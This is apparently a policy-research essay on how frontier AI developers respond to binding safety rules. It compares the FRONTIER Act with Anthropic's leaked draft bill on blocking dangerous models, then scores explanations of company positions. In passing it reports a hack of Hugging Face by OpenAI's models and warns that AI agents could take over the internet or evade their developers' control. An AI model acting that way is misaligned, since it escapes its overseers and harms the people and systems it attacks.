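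Even so, this was much more than Anthropic had accepted in 2024. A developer could lose the right to release new models because an evaluation was inadequate, even if no one had shown that a disaster was close. Anthropic's own summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said the power went beyond current law and the proposals then in Congress. But Anthropic also said in the framework that legislators could start with something lighter and mix the options. The framework is therefore good evidence that Anthropic accepted blocking authority in principle, but it gives little indication of which version the company would support.

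### OpenAI and the other developers

On 9 September, Lehane wrote for OpenAI that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". In March 2025 he had offered the federal government only voluntary cooperation. He now wanted "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", with common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity rules and incident reports. These requirements would apply to the handful of companies building the most capable models, and Lehane did not want them to become disguised restrictions on open models.

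He was less definite about stopping a model. He wrote that governments should set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and that OpenAI would halt work it could not make safe, as its own framework requires. But he did not say who would decide if OpenAI thought it had met the bar and a regulator disagreed. He also wanted countries to adopt compatible ways of deciding when to slow or stop development, and Altman has proposed an international forum, but neither proposal includes a body that could overrule a company. OpenAI had become more specific about developers' duties since 2023, when Altman called for an agency that could take licences away, but it was now vaguer about who would have power over developers.

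OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, left the same gap. It argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh (2026), in a commentary in *AI* on that month's proposals, noted that it named no government role or means of enforcement. Parekh also reported that OpenAI had disclosed a pause in September in the training of its most capable models. Pausing is costly, so this is some evidence that the company takes the risk seriously, though not that it would let a government order the next pause.

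In September Lehane also endorsed two California bills on the people who would do the testing. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and follow rules on independence, transparency and accountability. Both bills had passed the legislature and were on their way to Governor Newsom, so OpenAI's support came too late to change their contents.

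Lehane said the bills would regulate assessors and auditors but would not let either stop a release. The bills are still relevant to blocking, because a regulator that relies on outside assessors needs some assurance that those assessors are competent and independent. OpenAI would have preferred a federal law requiring technical assessments, with one set of standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. On this point, it asked for more than Anthropic's draft bill provided a few weeks later.

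In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body that would start with voluntary reviews. Companies could decline these reviews, so the body could not block a model at that stage. Of the three proposals, his would initially impose the least legal obligation.

There is less evidence about Meta and xAI. In 2025 Meta urged the government to resist pressure to restrict open models, so it seems unlikely to welcome a power to block models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Altman both responded favourably to a plan that Amodei published in September. The plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments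 then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and asked governments to require it of its competitors. But the second step depended largely on companies coordinating with one another. Musk's response is therefore evidence that he might coordinate with competitors, but it gives little indication of whether he would accept an order from a regulator. Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

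### The FRONTIER Act

Congress had a detailed text on blocking by July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte introduced, grew out of the discussion draft that he and Representative Trahan had released in June. It had three main layers:

- Large frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The bill defined them as companies that had taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and an independent auditor would check each year whether the company had complied with its own.
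- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a verification organisation that the Under Secretary had licensed. At least every six months, it would report on whether the company's safeguards were adequate.
- The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

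The bill's first layer already required more than California's SB 53, which lets each company decide how strict its framework is. The bill also required developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. That requirement would probably have covered the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which SB 53 did not cover.

In the second layer, the verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. There is no accepted way to calculate the chance that a model will contribute to mass deaths, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) raises a similar problem with any system in which auditors judge a company's argument that its model is safe. Westover wrote that researchers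 do not yet know how to make a convincing argument of that kind for a very capable model, so commercial pressure may turn the audits into a formality.

The licence was the bill's main protection against that. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had failed to correct it. But developers would still choose their own verifier, and the bill made verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct.

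A verifier that found the safeguards inadequate could not itself stop a release. It would recommend corrections, the developer would have 14 days to respond, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response was good enough. The findings would go to the Under Secretary, with a redacted version for the public. The verifier would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, and would then have 72 hours to do so. Safeguards could therefore be far from adequate without creating a danger that justified an emergency order.

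Under the emergency procedure, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without warning the developer if there was no time to do so. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. Commerce would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

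A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. If no final order had been issued, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. They could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

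Some of these provisions protected developers. The procedure would have been the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration that pressured a company informally would have had no enforceable order. But the bill defined an imminent catastrophic risk as one that was "present or impending", which is loose wording for such a broad power.

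Open models would be harder to control. An order would also apply to altered versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer and others acting with it, so someone who had already downloaded the weights and worked independently could keep using them. A blocking power would therefore matter mostly before release for a company such as Meta, while a company that keeps its weights private could have to withdraw a model at any time.

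The July text also preempted state rules on frontier-AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan later revised it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. It would reduce federal control over the content of safety plans in exchange for letting states keep writing stricter rules.

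OpenAI supported parts of this approach. It had welcomed the June draft without endorsing it, and in September Lehane wrote that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". The measures he listed overlap heavily with the bill's audits, assessments and incident reports. He did not mention emergency orders, the part that would reduce OpenAI's control the most.

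### Anthropic's draft bill

Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing congressional offices its own draft bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft and reported on it on 16 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A company spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". The table compares the draft with that framework and with FRONTIER's July text.

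| | Anthropic's framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft, leaked October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Independent and qualified; licensing, ratings or random assignment possible | Licensed, for very large developers | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Grounds for blocking | Missing reports, a poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
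| Who decides | An agency, directly or through the courts | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Before a full hearing | Temporary measures possible in an emergency | Order takes effect at once | No block until the court acts |
| Preemption | Only under a federal law at least as strong as the framework | State rules on frontier-AI transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar, plus state attempts to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

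The spokesperson's description was only partly accurate. The June framework included going to court as an option, but the draft dropped the non-emergency grounds for blocking models. A developer that had hired an unqualified evaluator could have lost the right to release new models under the framework, whereas the draft would have required the government to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

The draft also combined preemption with weaker powers, although Anthropic had written in June that Congress should not preempt state laws without a regime at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. How the draft compares with that framework depends partly on how Anthropic understood its list of options, but the draft's self-certified evaluators are hard to reconcile with a framework that had discussed licensing evaluators.

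The draft and FRONTIER used the same numerical thresholds, which came from California's SB 53. That law uses them to determine which risks a company must assess and report. The two federal texts also used them to determine when the government could intervene, and a threshold that works well for reporting may be too high for an emergency power. The draft also covered a narrower set of causes, since the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

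The word "imminent" may have been a bigger obstacle. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that within six to 12 months a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far above the $1 billion threshold, but a judge could reasonably decide that a danger six months away was not imminent. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could not then have blocked the model.

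If an evaluator concluded that a model already on sale could help an amateur make a biological weapon, either text would give it 72 hours to tell Commerce. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could suspend the model the same day and hold the hearing later. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, and the model would stay on sale until the court acted.

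### The critics' case and Anthropic's defence

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made the fullest comparison of Anthropic's draft bill with FRONTIER. He judged the draft much weaker and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. The critics he quoted objected to the thresholds and had three other main complaints.

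One concerned the evaluators. The draft let labs pay them, provided that payment did not depend on the results. It set no standards for who could do the work, and it would never have allowed Commerce to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". FRONTIER also let developers choose their verifiers, but a verifier that was too lenient could lose its licence.

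Critics also objected to how the court would decide. It would settle every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 53 and said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Judges would presumably hear about that harm anyway, because Commerce would have to prove the risk, but a statute that lists only the harm from blocking a model would encourage them to give that harm more weight.

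The third complaint was that the draft would have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder than under existing law to get a court order against a frontier model. The following month, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and asked for an injunction. Under the draft, a state court might not have been able to order OpenAI to suspend a model in such a case if the reason was catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, said that a law displacing state safety rules should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

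Hashim did think the draft had good provisions on company security, and that its ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research improved on FRONTIER. The draft imposed real duties, so it was not an attempt to avoid binding rules, but it was weakest where a public authority would have to overrule the company.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". He agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces or chemicals, and noted that the draft would not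 change the government's other national-security powers.

Mowshowitz replied that workplace-safety law is a poor precedent for a slow procedure, because it lets the government ask a court for a temporary order without notifying the employer. He also thought that ordinary industrial risks were the wrong comparison, because a regulator can restore a model it wrongly suspended, but nobody can reverse mass casualties or the permanent loss of control of an AI system. He concluded that the government should be able to suspend a model first and litigate afterwards.

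The fear that the government would abuse a power to block models deserves some weight. Hashim described Anthropic as a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted, and Mowshowitz wrote that the government had already dealt with Anthropic's Fable 5 model in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". FRONTIER would have let an official take a model off the market for up to 45 days before a court could review whether the decision was reasonable. A hostile administration could badly damage a company in that time, or extract concessions by threatening to block its model.

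But that fear justifies only the part of Anthropic's proposal that calls for a quick and independent review. It doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why the court should give no weight to an evaluator that the developer itself had hired. Those provisions would protect a developer from an honest finding as much as from a malicious one. Anthropic's June framework dealt with abuse better, through a temporary suspension that would end unless a court upheld it.

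Cimino conceded more on preemption. He wrote that Anthropic would revise the language to keep a role for states in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended the risk thresholds as California's own but said it was probably time to reconsider them. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the promised revision on 20 October, four days after the leak.

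### What Amodei said afterwards

Six weeks later the company's chief executive asked for something much stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and controls on the pace of the most advanced models.

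According to Parekh's summary, a government agency or third parties it licensed would test frontier models, and the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a release. The government would have to follow a defined administrative process, which Amodei included to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. An agency would also set capability thresholds and block models that reached them without matching safety and security measures. Parekh called this close to a licence to train, because the government could act without showing that a disaster was imminent.

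This answered several objections to the October draft. Licensed testers would replace self-certified ones, and the threshold system would remove the need to prove an emergency. It also partly answered another of Westover's criticisms, that blocking only deployment is like waiting until the edge of a cliff to brake. A model can be dangerous inside the company, or be stolen, before its release.

Amodei also changed his position on preemption. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz, one of the draft's harshest critics, agreed.

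On 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach, that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete draft, and that he had not read it. He acknowledged that the preemption language was too broad, but said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally take part in lobbying over the following months.

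If Amodei had not read the draft, it is weaker evidence of what he wanted, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to present to legislators. A spokesperson had confirmed in October that it represented the company's proposals, and Cimino had publicly defended its approach to blocking models. According to EconoTimes, Amodei faulted the document's scope and its preemption language, although critics had been at least as concerned about the court standard and the evaluators.

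The episode resembles OpenAI's retreat from the Illinois safe harbour in May. In both cases a company promoted a text that protected it, defended the text when it became controversial, and then distanced itself from the most criticised provision. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic followed the leak with a detailed proposal, set out in Amodei's November essay, that gives the government more power over the company. This will make it awkward for Anthropic to oppose a similar bill. But Amodei wrote the essay after the backlash, and its principles are not binding. For now, the essay shows what Anthropic is prepared to defend in public, but the October draft is better evidence of how it handles the details.

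### Has the dispute moved to who may stop a model?

Like the revised FRONTIER Act, two newer proposals in Congress would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. They would make developers choose whether to accept that power to block models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, according to Transformer. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

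The companies' general statements suggest where each would have difficulty with these bills, though they are not registered positions. Amodei's November principles overlap with much of the SAFE AI Act, including evaluators inside companies and a limit on the speed of progress, but the two could differ on liability. Amodei wanted developers to pay for harm when they had failed to take reasonable care, and a rule that made them pay for any unintended action might go further. OpenAI has supported independent assessments and wants governments to set limits on development, so its difficulty with both bills would be the enforcement power, which it has not yet discussed.

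The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so delay or uncertainty would count against the developer. Under Anthropic's framework, FRONTIER and the leaked draft, a developer may release a model unless somebody stops it. Aviation regulators also require approval for new aircraft designs, so the bill is closer to Amodei's comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration than anything Anthropic proposed in June or October.

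Anthropic and its critics now disagree mainly about who could stop a model, how much they would have to prove, and whether the model would stay available in the meantime, rather than about whether rules should be binding. FRONTIER's July text and Anthropic's draft were both mandatory, dealt with catastrophic risk, used the same numerical thresholds, and preempted state laws. Safety advocates still thought one was a serious proposal and the other a step backwards, mainly because the two differed on those three points.

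OpenAI no longer disputes that developers should have legal duties, but it has not offered to let a public authority make the final decision about its models. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive was still proposing to begin with voluntary reviews. Neither Meta's request on open models nor Musk's approval of Amodei's plan amounts to accepting a regulator. For Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's company, the older question of whether to accept binding rules at all remains open.

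## Which explanation best predicts the recorded positions?

None of the six possible explanations predicts developers' positions much better than a coin toss. In a sample of twelve positions, the explanations based on liability and on the level of government each predict seven correctly, while those based on the type of harm and on whether rules are binding each predict five. These totals depend on a few doubtful classifications and on the assumption that a company's public position shows what it wants. Political scientists who study business and welfare laws have good reasons to distrust that assumption.

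### Why a position is weak evidence of a preference

Companies sometimes support a law because they expect a worse one. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, argued that a group's stated position often reflects its estimate of the best result still available. They called such positions "induced" or "strategic" preferences. If legislators are choosing between two strict laws, a company will back the milder one, and anyone who looks only at that choice may conclude that the company wanted a strict law.

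OpenAI's support for SB 1119, California's law on children's chatbots, could be an example. The bill was likely to pass anyway, so the company's letter shows that it preferred the final text to a stricter one, but not whether it preferred that text to no law. O'Leary wrote that the support built on principles for teenagers that Altman had set out the year before, but those principles were for OpenAI's own product, so they don't show whether the company wanted a law.

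*The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman 2012) showed that strategic support can mislead historians. Business groups and their allies in Congress backed alternatives to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, shortly before it passed in 1965. Some scholars took this as evidence that business had wanted the programme. Broockman traced the record of John Byrnes, the senior Republican on the House committee responsible. In 1962 Byrnes told colleagues to argue that no further programme was necessary. By early 1965, after an election had given Medicare's supporters a large majority, he was proposing his own federal insurance plan and writing that "opposition to Medicare is not enough". He later recalled that the election had made it clear some federal programme would pass.

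Broockman lists four common reasons for misstating a preference. Political actors may exaggerate their support for a compromise that prevents something worse, or offer support to get access to negotiations. They may accept a law now to shape later politics. They may also withhold support they are willing to give, hoping to win concessions. Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 may be a case of withholding, since the company asked for all of its amendments but judged the bill worthwhile after legislators adopted some of them. However, it had left open the possibility of supporting a partly amended bill.

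Broockman's remedy is to compare what someone says at different times and to different audiences. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House Ways and Means Committee, defended his record on Medicare to groups of older voters but barely mentioned the programme to chambers of commerce. The same comparison is possible for Anthropic's position on the government's blocking authority. Its confidential draft bill would have given the government less power than either its June framework or Amodei's November essay, which suggests that Anthropic wanted to hand over less power than the public texts proposed.

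Private documents can mislead too. Byrnes argued for his plan in a closed committee session, then sat "stunned" when Mills added it to the Medicare bill. Anthropic may have written its draft with regard to what Congress would pass. An insincere position can also have real effects, since Byrnes's plan became a permanent part of Medicare.

This scepticism can go too far, because a sceptic can dismiss any support as tactical. The political scientist Peter Swenson, who disagrees with Broockman about Medicare, argued in *Misrepresented Interests* that scholars had mistakenly discounted evidence of business support for moderate reforms. Broockman partly addresses this problem in a later article, *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, by treating the strategic situation as a variable and asking whether the stated position changes with it.

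### Raising rivals' costs

A company may also sincerely want a rule because it will hurt competitors more than the company itself. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals. The dominant firm can profit from a measure that raises everyone's costs, because the rivals cut their output and the market price goes up. It does not have to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss first. One example is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the dominant firm.

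The strategy pays if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. In their model, this happens when:

ΔMC > ΔAC × [1 + d / ((1 − m) × s)]

ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. The firm's market share is m, while d and s measure how strongly customers' demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. If m is one half, d is 1 and s is 2, the bracket equals 2, so the rivals' marginal cost has to rise by more than twice as much as the firm's average cost. The condition gets harder to meet as the firm's share grows, because smaller rivals have less effect on the price. Nobody has reliable values for these quantities in the market for frontier models, so the formula mainly shows what to look for.

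OpenAI's request that California require monitoring during development fits part of this model, because the company already did such monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) similarly argued that smaller companies would have to build whole departments to comply with the federal rules OpenAI requested in September.

That argument doesn't account for the lighter treatment of small developers in both SB 53 and the federal rules that Lehane proposed. OpenAI itself raised the burden on small developers in its 2025 letter to Newsom, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The rivals with the most to lose would be large developers that do little monitoring. xAI may be one, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful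 safety team there.

The theory fits 2024 less well. Opponents of SB 1047 often called it an attempt by large companies to write rules that suited them. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed it. OpenAI opposed the bill even though it would have burdened Meta's open models more than OpenAI's.

### Other problems with this record

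Trade associations filed many of the positions on AI bills, but Swenson called it a "hazardous inferential leap" to go from the official positions of national business organisations to what businesses think. Chapin (2019), a historian commenting on his work, agreed that associations often lacked strong support from their members when they opposed reforms. Anthropic's disagreements with TechNet over SB 1047 and SB 53 show the same gap between an association's position and a company's.

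Legislators also amend bills to win support, so a company's final position may concern a very different text from the one it first considered. Broockman mentions drug companies that backed the Affordable Care Act of 2010 in exchange for concessions, although many of them seem not to have wanted even the amended act to pass. A dataset that codes a company as supporting a bill therefore has to specify which version.

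Support that comes after a bill has passed is even harder to interpret. Hacker and Pierson give three reasons why businesses may come to support an existing law: they see no prospect of repealing it, they have managed to soften it in practice, or they have changed their minds. Meta's praise for SB 53 is consistent with all three.

AI companies sometimes endorse rules that impose duties only on others. AB 1864, one of the California bills that Lehane endorsed in September 2026, would require companies that synthesise genes to follow federal screening standards. OpenAI's support for it is very weak evidence of which rules the company would accept for itself.

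Companies choose which proposals to comment on. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had said nothing about a proposal by Florida's attorney general for criminal sanctions against AI companies, including a power to suspend their operations in the state. A list of public positions leaves out such silences, so it probably underestimates companies' resistance to the harshest proposals.

### How the scoring works

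Each of the twelve cases in the sample pairs a company with a measure. A company counts as accepting a measure if it signed the measure, asked for it to become law or said that it would do more good than harm. A company counts as resisting if it opposed the measure, refused to sign it or asked to be excused from complying.

Only a company's own statements count, not filings by associations, and statements made after a bill became law are excluded. If legislators changed a bill, the code records the company's position on the last version the company addressed. If the company changed its position but the text stayed the same, the code records the earlier position, since the later one may be a response to criticism.

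Each explanation has to make a firm prediction in every case, using one rule:

- **Harm type:** developers accept measures on catastrophic risk and resist measures on present harms. The European code covers both, but Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone, so the prediction is that it would accept.
- **Bindingness:** developers accept measures that impose no legal duty on them and resist the rest.
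- **Cost beyond current practice:** developers resist measures that would require them to do substantially more than they already do, such as undergo a new outside audit.
- **Liability:** developers resist measures that would make them pay for more kinds of damage and accept the others.
- **State or federal level:** developers resist measures from US states and accept the others.
- **Official discretion:** developers resist measures that let an official or a court judge whether their safeguards are good enough or whether they may release a model. This is the graded voluntary-versus-binding explanation with its cut-off fixed in advance.

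The recorded position on the FRONTIER Act's audits dates from September 2026, when Lehane backed them at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this OpenAI's first support for a federal mandate of this kind. A tick in the table means the explanation predicted the position correctly.

| Company and measure | Position | Harm type | Binding | Cost | Liability | Level | Discretion |
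|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SB 1047 | Resists | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Google, SB 1047 | Resists | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Meta, SB 1047 | Resists | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Anthropic, SB 1047 | Accepts | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Anthropic, SB 53 | Accepts | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| OpenAI, SB 53 | Resists | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Meta, European code | Resists | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
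| OpenAI, SB 3444 | Accepts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Anthropic, SB 3444 | Resists | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| OpenAI, SB 1119 | Accepts | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| OpenAI, FRONTIER Act's audits | Accepts | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Anthropic, blocking authority | Accepts | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Correct out of 12 | | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

All six explanations get OpenAI's support for SB 1119 wrong. It is also the position that Hacker and Pierson's argument fits best, because some law on the subject was coming whatever OpenAI did. An explanation based on what companies want will miss positions they take because their first choice is no longer available.

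Some correct predictions are weak evidence for an explanation. The state-or-federal explanation predicts that Anthropic would oppose SB 3444 because it is a state bill, in Illinois, but Anthropic objected to the bill's protection from liability. The cost explanation predicts Meta's refusal to sign the European code only if Meta was right that the code demanded more than the law did.

The cost rule is also the hardest to apply. OpenAI's (2026) letter on SB 1119 described existing protections that matched many of the bill's requirements, but the table lists the bill as costly because of its audits. A looser rule, under which a measure is not costly if a company already does most of what it requires, would predict OpenAI's support for the bill. But it would probably also predict that OpenAI would accept SB 1047, which the company opposed.

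### How far the result depends on the choices

The next table shows how many predictions are correct after each of five changes. One leaves out 2026, three each reverse one doubtful code, and one counts the three companies that resisted SB 1047 as a single case.

| Explanation | All 12 | 2024–2025 only (of 7) | Anthropic resists SB 1047 | OpenAI accepts SB 53 | Anthropic resists blocking | SB 1047 opponents as one case (of 10) |
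|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm type | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Bindingness | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Cost | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Liability | 7 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Level | 7 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Discretion | 6 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Leaving out the 2026 cases makes the biggest difference to the two explanations that prompted this debate. Up to the end of 2025, harm type correctly predicts two of the seven cases and bindingness four. Those cases alone would give good reason to prefer bindingness, at least in this comparison. Of the five cases from 2026, harm type correctly predicts three and bindingness one, because OpenAI and Anthropic both began to ask for binding rules on catastrophic risk.

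The reversed codes are all plausible because Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign SB 1047, OpenAI was formally neutral on SB 53, and Anthropic's confidential draft would have made models hard to block. If Anthropic's position on blocking is coded as resistance, cost and discretion predict the recorded positions better than liability and level of government do.

### Why twelve cases cannot settle the matter

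The twelve cases are not independent. OpenAI and Anthropic account for nine of them, and their later positions partly respond to their earlier ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta also resisted the same bill in the same summer, partly for the same reasons. Every explanation except harm type predicts all three of those positions correctly. If the three are counted as one case, harm type moves from joint last to joint first.

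SB 1047 doesn't help distinguish between the other five explanations either, because it was a binding, costly state bill that created liability and gave officials power. More cases would help only if they had some of these features without the others. OpenAI's support for audits in a Massachusetts bill, which Lehane mentioned in September, would add little evidence because the company had already backed audits in Illinois.

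Chance could also produce these totals. Someone who tossed a coin for each case would get seven or more right about 39 per cent of the time, and the best of six explanations is even more likely to reach that total by chance. Much of the strict bindingness explanation's appeal also comes from the fight over SB 1047, so the fact that it predicts OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's opposition to that bill is little evidence for it.

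Two crude guesses fit the recorded positions better than any of the six explanations. The guess that Anthropic accepts every rule and the other companies resist every rule gets eight cases right. The guess that every company resisted until the end of 2025 and accepted from 2026 gets nine. Both were made after looking at the positions, so neither has passed a test, and neither explains why companies behave as they do. But their success suggests that the company and the date matter at least as much as the features of the rule.

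### How others have coded the same positions

The Future of Life Institute has the most systematic record of companies' positions, but it collects them to assess how responsibly companies behave, whereas the scoring here tests why they take those positions. The institute introduced the relevant indicator in July 2025 as *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) and was calling it policy engagement by November. The indicator describes positions in words and includes Chinese developers.

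In the 2026 index, policy engagement is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. Seven reviewers grade whole domains and choose their own weights, so the grades don't show how much a company's lobbying affected them. Anthropic received a B+ in that domain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI supported SB 1119 or the audits in the FRONTIER Act.

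The index does report a finding close to Broockman's warning. It reports that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. It therefore treats stated commitments as an unreliable guide to what these companies do.

Details can also drop out between editions. In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI tried to limit liability for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, which would support the liability explanation. The institute left this out of its November summary of the same lobbying.

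The institute's codes differ from the ones used here in two main ways, both on SB 53. The institute records no public stance for OpenAI, and it uses TechNet's opposition to represent Google's position. Dropping OpenAI's case leaves the liability explanation alone in the lead, with seven of eleven predictions correct. Adding Google as a company that resisted SB 53 then restores all six original totals, because each explanation predicts the same position for Google as for OpenAI.
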